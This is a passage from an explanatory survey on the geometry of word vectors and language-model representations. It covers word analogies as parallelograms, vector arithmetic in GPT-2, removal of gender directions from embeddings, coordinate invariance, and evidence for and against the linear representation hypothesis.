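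| Prince William will one day be | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No: 1 − 0 ≠ 0 − 0 |

The last text requires the next word to be both royal and male. Logarithms solve this problem for co-occurrence ratios but not here, because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis looked for categories of words rather than parallelograms. They calculated the table for 1,000 words and 10,000 short texts from each of two collections, children's stories and Wikipedia articles. Words with the same pattern of positive and negative entries in the first five to seven directions formed recognisable groups, such as past-tense verbs, months and proper names, although single directions had no clear meaning. They found similar groups in GPT-2, but factorising its full table would have taken too much computation, so they took the directions from the model's output vectors. The GPT-2 result therefore shows that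 the vectors contain such groups, but not that the table of possible next words produced them.

A small two-layer transformer learned to separate animals from plants before it learned finer distinctions. The singular values predict this order, although the proof requires squared error instead of the loss that language models use.

### How depth and training time change the offsets

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, calculate how parallel the offsets are throughout training. Their basic case has two concepts, such as shape and colour, and four classes: red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles. They compare the offset from circle to square among red objects with the corresponding offset among blue ones, and call the cosine between the two "abstraction", a term from neuroscience.

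The cosine depends on two eigenvalues of the table of dot products between the network's internal vectors. One, λ_S, belongs to shape, and the other, λ_SC, to the product of shape and colour:

cosine = (λ_S − λ_SC)/(λ_S + λ_SC).

The same formula applies to the royal example in the attribute model of Korchinski and colleagues, where the eigenvalues of M were 0.8 for gender and 0.48 for the product of royalty and gender. In vectors that reproduce M, the offsets *queen* − *king* and *woman* − *man* therefore have a cosine of (0.8 − 0.48)/(0.8 + 0.48) = 0.25. In vectors made from ln M, the cosine is 1.

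To solve the training process exactly, Yang and colleagues assume squared error, no non-linear functions, and data that treat the two values of each concept symmetrically. They also assume that the last set of weights is always the best one for the current internal vectors. Instead of a table of words and contexts, the network learns from the relationship between the inputs and the desired outputs. If the offsets have cosine α_x in the inputs and α_y in the desired outputs, then for L hidden layers the cosine in the last one ends up at α, where

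arctanh α = (arctanh α_x + L·arctanh α_y)/(L + 1).

Suppose the offsets are perpendicular in the inputs and have a cosine of 0.6 in the desired outputs. Their final cosine is 0.33 with one hidden layer, 0.48 with three and 0.55 with nine. Depth makes the offsets more parallel here because they are more parallel in the desired outputs than in the inputs.

The cosine can be higher during training than at the end. If the data favour shape over the product term, the model learns shape first, and the offsets become nearly parallel before it fully learns the product term. With very small starting weights, this stage can last so long that it looks permanent. Word vectors made from M behave similarly as they gain dimensions. Yang and colleagues confirmed the predictions about depth and starting weights in small image-recognition networks.

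Real language models also contain non-linear functions. For two common kinds, Yang and colleagues proved that, in an infinitely wide network, applying the function cannot make the offsets more parallel and usually makes them less so. They tested this in Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, using 18 pairs of languages with 80 word pairs each, such as *man* and *hombre*. Switching off the non-linear function just before the measurement point made the offsets more parallel for all 18 language pairs. Classifiers trained to recognise the language also became about one percentage point more accurate on average. The experiment supports the result about non-linear functions, but it doesn't test whether the theory of training holds for language models.

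### Adding a vector inside GPT-2

The most direct evidence that a language model uses vector addition comes from Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*. They applied the output table of GPT-2 Medium after each layer to see which token ranked highest. When they gave one other capital as an example and asked for the capital of Poland, the top token was *Poland* in layers 15 to 18 and *Warsaw* from layer 19. Layer 19's feed-forward network, which processes each position separately, caused the change by adding a single vector.

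If this vector represents "capital of", it should work for other countries too. Merullo and colleagues gave the model a meaningless text that repeats the words "table mug free China", so that it would predict *China*. They then replaced the feed-forward outputs in the last six layers with the vector from the Polish example, and the prediction became *Beijing*. They repeated the test with other countries, and with vectors for two other tasks:

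| Task | Right answer became the top token | No real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals of countries | 21.3% | 37% |
| Capitalising a word | 53.5% | 4% |
| Past tense | 7.8% | 19% |

The right answer often moved up the ranking without reaching first place. For capitals, it rose from about tenth to third on average. The success rates are modest, but each vector came from only one example, and subtracting the capitalising vector had the opposite effect, as expected of an offset.

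The mechanism did not appear in tasks where several inputs share an answer, such as naming a country's official language, and results for plurals were mixed. In GPT-J, a larger model, the method worked well for capitalising but only weakly for capitals and the past tense. When the prompt already contained the answer, the model copied it without these steps. In BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, removing 24 feed-forward networks reduced accuracy by 17% on a task whose answer was in the prompt and by 73% on a version that required the model to capitalise the answer.

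Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, proved that a one-layer transformer can learn this kind of addition. In their model of the data, a query such as *China* has the vector 0.1a + b and its answer a + b, where a represents the task and b the particular item. The offset from query to answer is therefore 0.9a for every item. When trained on questions and answers, the network learns to extract a from the examples in a prompt and add it to the query. When trained only on lists of word pairs, it also memorises some of the b vectors and continues to make mistakes. The model of the data assumes the parallelograms, so the theorem explains how a network could learn to use them but not where they come from. Bu and colleagues limit their claim to recalling facts with single-token answers.

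### Searching for parallelograms

Merullo and colleagues started from known relations, but Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, searched for parallelograms without specifying the relations in advance. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. These directions, called features, are often easier to interpret than the model's individual neurons. Li and colleagues calculated the differences between all pairs of features in Gemma-2-2b and grouped the similar ones. If the features form parallelograms, the differences for one relation should fall in the same group, but the search found mostly noise.

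To find out why, Li and colleagues looked at the model's internal vectors for known word pairs in its earliest layer. *Austria*, *Vienna*, *Switzerland* and *Bern* formed a poor parallelogram, even allowing for offsets of different lengths. The direction of greatest variation mainly represented word length, and *Switzerland* is much longer than the other three. After they used linear discriminant analysis to remove such irrelevant variation, the offsets for each relation formed much tighter groups. Some improvement was inevitable, because this method chooses directions in which offsets from the same relation agree and those from different relations differ. The improvement was also in these internal vectors, not in the features where the original search had failed.

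Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, found stronger evidence in Llama-2-7b. Attention heads move information between positions in a transformer, and earlier work had found that some copy a word's meaning and others its exact spelling. Feucht and colleagues added up the weights of the 80 strongest heads of each kind and used the result to filter the model's internal vectors. Because they chose the heads for their copying behaviour rather than their performance on analogies, the test is less circular than the one with discriminant analysis.

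They put each word after a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to", and repeated the analogy test from 2013. The meaning filter raised accuracy from 47% to 80% on analogies such as *Athens* − *Greece* + *China* = *Beijing*. The spelling filter worked better for changes of form, such as *coding* − *code* + *dance* = *dancing*. As few as 256 of the 4,096 dimensions were enough. The test was easier than the usual one because the only candidate answers were words in the same task. It was also harder because words from the question were allowed as answers, and when the method failed, it often returned one of them.

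Feucht and colleagues did not expect offsets to work for opposites. An offset that leads from *possible* to *impossible* and also back must equal its own negative, so it must be zero. Offsets also failed for several relations in which many words share one answer, as they had for Merullo and colleagues.

In the study by Liu and colleagues, parallelograms in language models' internal vectors predicted human ratings of analogies only weakly, and even more weakly when the vectors came from words inside a complete analogy instead of words on their own. Part of the reason for the weak predictions may be that both tests used unfiltered vectors, in which information about spelling or word length could hide a parallelogram that exists in a few hundred dimensions.

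### What carries over from word vectors

The link between output offsets and probability ratios holds for any model with a softmax, regardless of depth. The output vectors can therefore form an exact parallelogram only if the model's predictions satisfy the ratio condition. Apart from this result, none of the theorems covers a full transformer, with many non-linear layers and fewer dimensions than tokens, trained on ordinary text.

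The formula PMI − ln k and the solution based on M* don't transfer to language models, because both follow from the way SGNS scores single pairs of words. The patterns in the text may still have similar effects, as the circles of months in Gemma 2 2B suggest. Even the softmax identity doesn't directly explain input vectors, because every layer of the model lies between them and the prediction.

Experiments on particular models have found vector addition in GPT-2 Medium and parallelograms in the filtered vectors of Llama-2-7b. Evidence from newer models is more limited. For instance, Yang and colleagues tested only translations in Gemma 4.

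## What a direction in the vector space can be taken to mean

If *woman* − *man* and *queen* − *king* point in roughly the same direction, it seems natural to call that direction "gender" and conclude that the vectors represent gender along it. The linear representation hypothesis is the broader claim that all neural networks encode concepts as directions in their internal vector spaces. In an early test in 2016, researchers tried to remove a concept from word vectors by deleting its direction.

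### Deleting the gender direction

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied the word2vec vectors trained on Google News, in which *nurse* is closer to *female* than to *male*. They compared the offsets between the words in ten pairs, such as *she* and *he*, *mother* and *father*, and *Mary* and *John*. The offsets were not parallel, which they attribute to differences in the pairs' other associations, to words with a second meaning (*grandfather* is also a verb), and to the noise in any finite text. But one direction accounted for most of the variation in the offsets, far more than any direction does in ten random vectors. They took this as the gender direction, g.

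The offsets capture some associations that people also make. When Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked occupations along the direction from *she* to *he*, the ranking had a correlation of 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of gender stereotypes. It had a correlation of 0.81 with the same ranking made from GloVe vectors trained on web pages.

To remove gender from a word w that ought to be neutral, they subtracted its component along g,

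w ← w − (w·g)g,

and rescaled the result to length one. They also adjusted pairs like *grandmother* and *grandfather* so that every neutral word was equally close to both. Before the change, most raters saw a gender stereotype in 19% of the 150 top-ranked *she*–*he* analogies, and afterwards in 6%. Such lists depend heavily on the settings, as Nissim and colleagues later showed, but accuracy on the Microsoft analogies stayed at 57.0%. The vectors seemed to have lost many of the stereotypes and little else.

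Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found that most of the gender information remained after the gender direction was removed. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words according to the original vectors, leaving out words like *mother* that have a gender by definition. A clustering algorithm, given no labels, split the altered vectors into two groups that matched the original gender associations for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the removal. A classifier trained on 1,000 labelled words predicted the associations of 4,000 others with 88.88% accuracy, down from 98.25%. Another method trains GloVe to put most gender information in the last coordinate, which users can then delete. With that method, the classifier still reached 96.53%.

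Removing g changes the dot product of two words w and u by only (w·g)(u·g), and the average size of an occupation's component along g was 0.08. If two occupations with that component have a cosine of 0.5, removing g and rescaling lowers it to about 0.497. *Nurse* no longer leans towards *she*, but it is still close to *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*.

Some of what Gonen and Goldberg recovered may be topic as much as gender. The most male words included *rookie* and *training camp*, and the most female ones *petite* and *breastfeeding*, so the male group could partly reflect sport, and the female group clothing and family. Removing one direction doesn't work because gender is correlated with many topics in real text, and the vectors encode those topics in other directions. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction can measure a word's gender association but "does not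 determine it".

### What the training loss leaves open

A further difficulty is that the SGNS loss doesn't fix the angles between word vectors. Let A be any invertible matrix, multiply every word vector by A, and multiply every context vector by the inverse transpose of A. The new dot products are

(Av)·((A⁻¹)ᵀc) = vᵀAᵀ(Aᵀ)⁻¹c = v·c.

The loss depends on the vectors only through these dot products, so it stays the same. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019) point out in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* that this holds for GloVe too.

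For a two-dimensional example, let A multiply the first coordinate by 4:

| Word | Original vector | New vector |
|---|---|---|
| king | (1, 2) | (4, 2) |
| queen | (−1, 2) | (−4, 2) |
| man | (1, −2) | (4, −2) |
| woman | (−1, −2) | (−4, −2) |

The inverse transpose divides the first coordinate of each context vector by 4, so a context vector of (1, 1) becomes (0.25, 1). Its dot product with *king* is 3 in both versions, and its dot product with *queen* is 1. The four words also still form a parallelogram, since *king* − *man* and *queen* − *woman* are both (0, 4) before and after. But the cosine of *king* with *queen* falls from 0.6 to −0.6, while its cosine with *man* rises from −0.6 to 0.6. The nearest neighbour of *king* therefore changes from *queen* to *man*, although both sets of vectors make exactly the same predictions.

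With 300 dimensions, A has 90,000 degrees of freedom. Rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling preserve all cosines, but they account for only 44,851 of these, and the other 45,149 change the cosines. An exact parallelogram passes the 3CosAdd test whatever A is, because *king* − *man* + *woman* is always exactly *queen*. Real parallelograms are only approximate, so their scores can change with A. Carrington and colleagues therefore suggest that some reported differences between kinds of word vector may come from an arbitrary choice among equally good solutions. For example, researchers who use singular value decomposition often scale each direction by a power of its singular value and tune the power for the best test scores, although every power fits the table equally well.

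If each word has a single vector, as in the solvable model of Karkada and colleagues, the choice of A is much more restricted. The word and context vectors must still be equal after the change, which requires A = (A⁻¹)ᵀ, or AᵀA = I, provided that the vectors span the space. Only rotations and reflections satisfy this, and they preserve every length and angle. According to *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues, 2025), a penalty on the lengths of both sets of vectors has the same effect.

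Yrjänäinen and colleagues go further and make the solution unique by fixing as many context vectors as there are dimensions. This makes separate solutions comparable, but the angles depend on the values chosen for the fixed vectors. Ordinary SGNS training has neither a penalty nor fixed vectors, so its cosines depend on the starting values and the training procedure as well as on the text.

### Choosing an inner product

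Language models have the same freedom in their last layer, between the internal vectors and the output vectors. Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proposed replacing the ordinary dot product of two output directions x and y with

⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀΣ⁻¹y,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the vocabulary. Multiplying all output vectors by A turns Σ into AΣAᵀ, and the two changes cancel. In the example above, the covariance matrix of the four words has 1 and 4 on its diagonal before the change and 16 and 4 after it. The product of *king* and *queen* is −1/1 + 4/4 = 0 before and −16/16 + 4/4 = 0 after.

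Park and colleagues defined an inner product under which concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, should be perpendicular. The concepts they tested in LLaMA-2 mostly were. They also showed that this inner product connects three meanings of linear representation: the offsets for a concept share a direction, a probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it.

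The perpendicular directions are weaker evidence than they appear. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) cites an objection by Golechha and colleagues that such directions can arise without any learned concepts. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, like that of the smallest LLaMA-2, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, typically with a cosine of only about 1/64. The inner product can also create right angles. If Σ is computed from only the four corners of a parallelogram, the new inner product turns any parallelogram into a square. A real vocabulary is much larger, so it doesn't force this result, but the example shows why perpendicularity needs a comparison with random words.

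Yao and colleagues argue that a claim about directions is incomplete until it specifies which changes of coordinates count as leaving the representation the same. The allowed changes form a group, and a larger group leaves fewer properties intact:

| Allowed changes, with or without shifting the origin | What they preserve |
|---|---|
| Any invertible matrix | Equal and parallel offsets, shared planes |
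| Rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling | Also angles between offsets, and which word is nearest by distance |
| Rotations and reflections | Also lengths and distances |

Programs store offsets and the weights of linear probes in the same way, but the two transform differently. An offset is multiplied by A, while a probe's weights are multiplied by the inverse transpose of A, as context vectors are. In the example, the offset *king* − *queen* goes from (2, 0) to (8, 0), and a probe with weights (1, 1) becomes (0.25, 1). Their cosine drops from 0.71 to 0.24, although the probe still gives each word the same score as before. Comparing a probe with an offset by their cosine, as researchers often do, therefore presupposes a choice of inner product.

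The same freedom exists in parts of a transformer. An attention head compares positions by taking dot products of queries and keys. In the basic design, one can multiply the queries by an invertible matrix A and the keys by its inverse transpose without changing the model's output. The cosines between keys therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of A, although the model's main internal vectors stay the same. Yao and colleagues give the example of KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding keys according to their cosines. It could discard different tokens in two versions of a model that compute the same function.

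Training produces one particular set of vectors, and the angles between them can be measured. Yao and colleagues accept this, but hold that the angles describe only that training run until someone shows that they recur in others. The correlation of 0.81 between occupations in word2vec and GloVe is some evidence that they do.

### Shared, readable and used

A concept can be a shared offset without being readable by a linear probe. If three word pairs lie on a line, running from 1 to 2, from 3 to 4 and from 5 to 6, they share an offset of 1, but no single cut-off separates the first words (1, 3 and 5) from the second (2, 4 and 6). Conversely, a weighted sum of coordinates can recover a year from its vector even though the steps between years have no common offset.

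Exact readability can produce parallelograms by itself, however, as with the four writers and nonwriters in *Exact semantic readout from compressed vector representations*. To see why, let v₁ be a published writer, v₂ an unpublished writer, v₃ a published nonwriter and v₄ an unpublished nonwriter. Suppose one linear readout gives exactly 1 for writers and 0 for nonwriters, and another does the same for being published. For the combination v₁ − v₂ − v₃ + v₄, the readouts give

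1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0 and 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0,

and any constants in them cancel. In two dimensions, only the zero vector gives zero for both, so v₁ − v₂ = v₃ − v₄. In three dimensions, the four vectors could be the corners of a tetrahedron instead, and both properties would still be perfectly readable. A parallelogram may therefore show only that two readable properties had to fit into very few dimensions.

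Real word vectors are much less exact than this. The same paper tested 76 properties that people had listed for 532 everyday words, using 300-entry GloVe vectors. Although 76 dimensions are enough to read out all the properties exactly, none could be read out exactly from the GloVe vectors. The median error was about half that of always guessing the average. Linear probes did much better at the easier task of separating words with a property from words without it. On words left out of training, they typically ranked a word with the property above one without it 95% of the time.

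To show that a model uses a direction, researchers have to intervene by changing the vector and checking whether the output changes as predicted. A shared offset or an accurate probe is not enough. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether categories could be read from a model's vectors and whether the model used the directions that encode them. They learned a direction for each category in a hierarchy, such as "part of France" or "part of Germany". To test readability, they checked whether the directions identified the right category for items from branches of the hierarchy not used in training. To test use, they subtracted one direction from the internal vector for *Paris*, added another, and checked whether *Germany* became a more likely continuation than *France*.

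| Model | People, category read correctly | People, output changed | Organisms, category read correctly | Organisms, output changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 92% | 69% | 90% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 64% | 75% | 53% |
| Qwen3 8B | 92% | 46% | 81% | 35% |
| Qwen3 14B | 85% | 25% | 80% | 12% |

In Qwen3 14B, the directions identified an organism's category 80% of the time, but editing them changed the output as intended only 12% of the time. The model may still use them, because the edit may have been too weak or in the wrong place. A successful edit shows that the output responds to the direction, but the model might normally reach its answers without relying on it.

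The evidence needed depends on the claim. If a relation has a shared offset, the offsets of true pairs should be more alike than those of shuffled pairs, as in the test by Fournier and colleagues. A probe should work on words it was not trained on. A claim that a model uses a direction needs an intervention with a specific predicted effect, as when a vector changed GPT-2's answer from *China* to *Beijing*. SGNS vectors have no later layers that could use a direction, so a claim about use has to be about another program that takes the vectors as input. Gonen and Goldberg, for example, worry that a program screening job applications could pick up gender from words that are supposed to be neutral.

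### A hypothesis that can fail

Nelson Elhage and colleagues popularised the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Lee, Canby and colleagues counted two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They argue that most of these papers don't treat it as a hypothesis that evidence could refute.

The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent all their features as directions. Counterexamples include weekdays and months, which some networks represent as circles, and small recurrent networks that store a token's position in concentric layers. The weak version is only that some features are directions. No experiment can refute it, because finding a feature that isn't a direction doesn't rule out that others are.

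Results also depend on how researchers define the feature. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes distinguished black pieces from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. The main theoretical results, including those of Park and colleagues, apply to a model's last layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers.

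Lee and colleagues propose that each claim should specify one model, one location in it, one feature and one set of data. Saying that a feature is linearly represented then means that a linear readout recovers it with an error below a stated limit. Saying that the model uses the feature is a separate claim, and testing it requires an intervention.

Counting a concept as linearly represented if a linear probe can read it makes the hypothesis testable, but also changes its meaning. Suppose the 12 months lie evenly around a circle. If a probe scores each month by a dot product with that month's own vector, the correct month always scores highest. The months are therefore linearly represented under the new definition, even though the survey lists their circle as a counterexample to the old one. The claim that a probe can read a concept is weaker than the claim that each concept has a single direction,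 and much weaker than the claim that there is a common offset.

### The case for directions

Defenders of the hypothesis can accept most of these criticisms, because it doesn't require every concept to be a direction or unrelated concepts to be perpendicular. But the vector space must have enough room for the concepts that are directions. A model has a few thousand dimensions and presumably many more concepts, so the concepts can't each have their own dimension.

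Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how much room there is. In their framework, each of m features has a representation vector a, and a text's internal vector is the sum of the a's for its features, each multiplied by the feature's strength. Each feature also has a probe vector b, whose dot product with the sum should recover its strength. If at most k features are present at once, the number of dimensions needed for small errors is at most proportional to

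k² log m.

For a fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Going from a thousand features to a million doubles log m, so doubling the number of dimensions is enough. The proof uses random directions, which are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions. If ten features are present and each disturbs the reading of another by at most 0.01, the total error stays below 0.1.

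Garg and colleagues also proved a lower bound that is nearly as high, which shows that linear readout needs more dimensions than non-linear readout. With non-linear readout, about k log(m/k) dimensions would be enough, so doubling the number of features present requires roughly twice the dimensions instead of four times. The bounds leave out constant factors, so they don't give a figure for any particular model. They show that the space has room for very many readable directions, but not that training produces them.

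The same framework shows why concepts don't have to be perpendicular. Let the representation vectors for "cat" and "happy" be (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which are 53° apart. The probe vectors (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) still read each feature perfectly, because each is perpendicular to the other feature's representation vector. But the direction to add for "cat" is 37° from the direction for reading it, so "the cat direction" could mean either one, even in this ideal case.

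Defenders can also point to successful interventions, such as strengthening one learned direction in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, which made the model bring up the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Lee and colleagues, Merullo and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-J and OLMo 7B represent relations linearly when the words often occur together in the training text, as countries and capitals do, but not for rarer combinations, such as companies and their chief executives. This fits the theories that trace word analogies to co-occurrence, although the correlation doesn't show that frequency is the cause.

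A plain sum of concepts also cannot record order, so it gives the sequences 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 the same vector. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, therefore propose that networks combine each item with its role, such as "second position" or "subject", and add up the combinations. Each item's vector f and its role's vector r form a matrix f rᵀ, and a linear map turns the sum of these matrices into the internal vector. Replacing 1 with 5 in second position then adds the same vector whatever the other items are, because the other terms stay the same. The same formula also accounts for linear probes.

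Small recurrent networks trained to copy or reverse sequences could still give the right output 99.97% of the time when their vectors were replaced with ones built from this formula. In three large language models, the formula accounted for at least 60% of the variation in the internal vectors for simple sentences. If the formula is right, the offset above means "5 instead of 1 in second position", and replacing 1 with 5 in third position generally adds a different vector.
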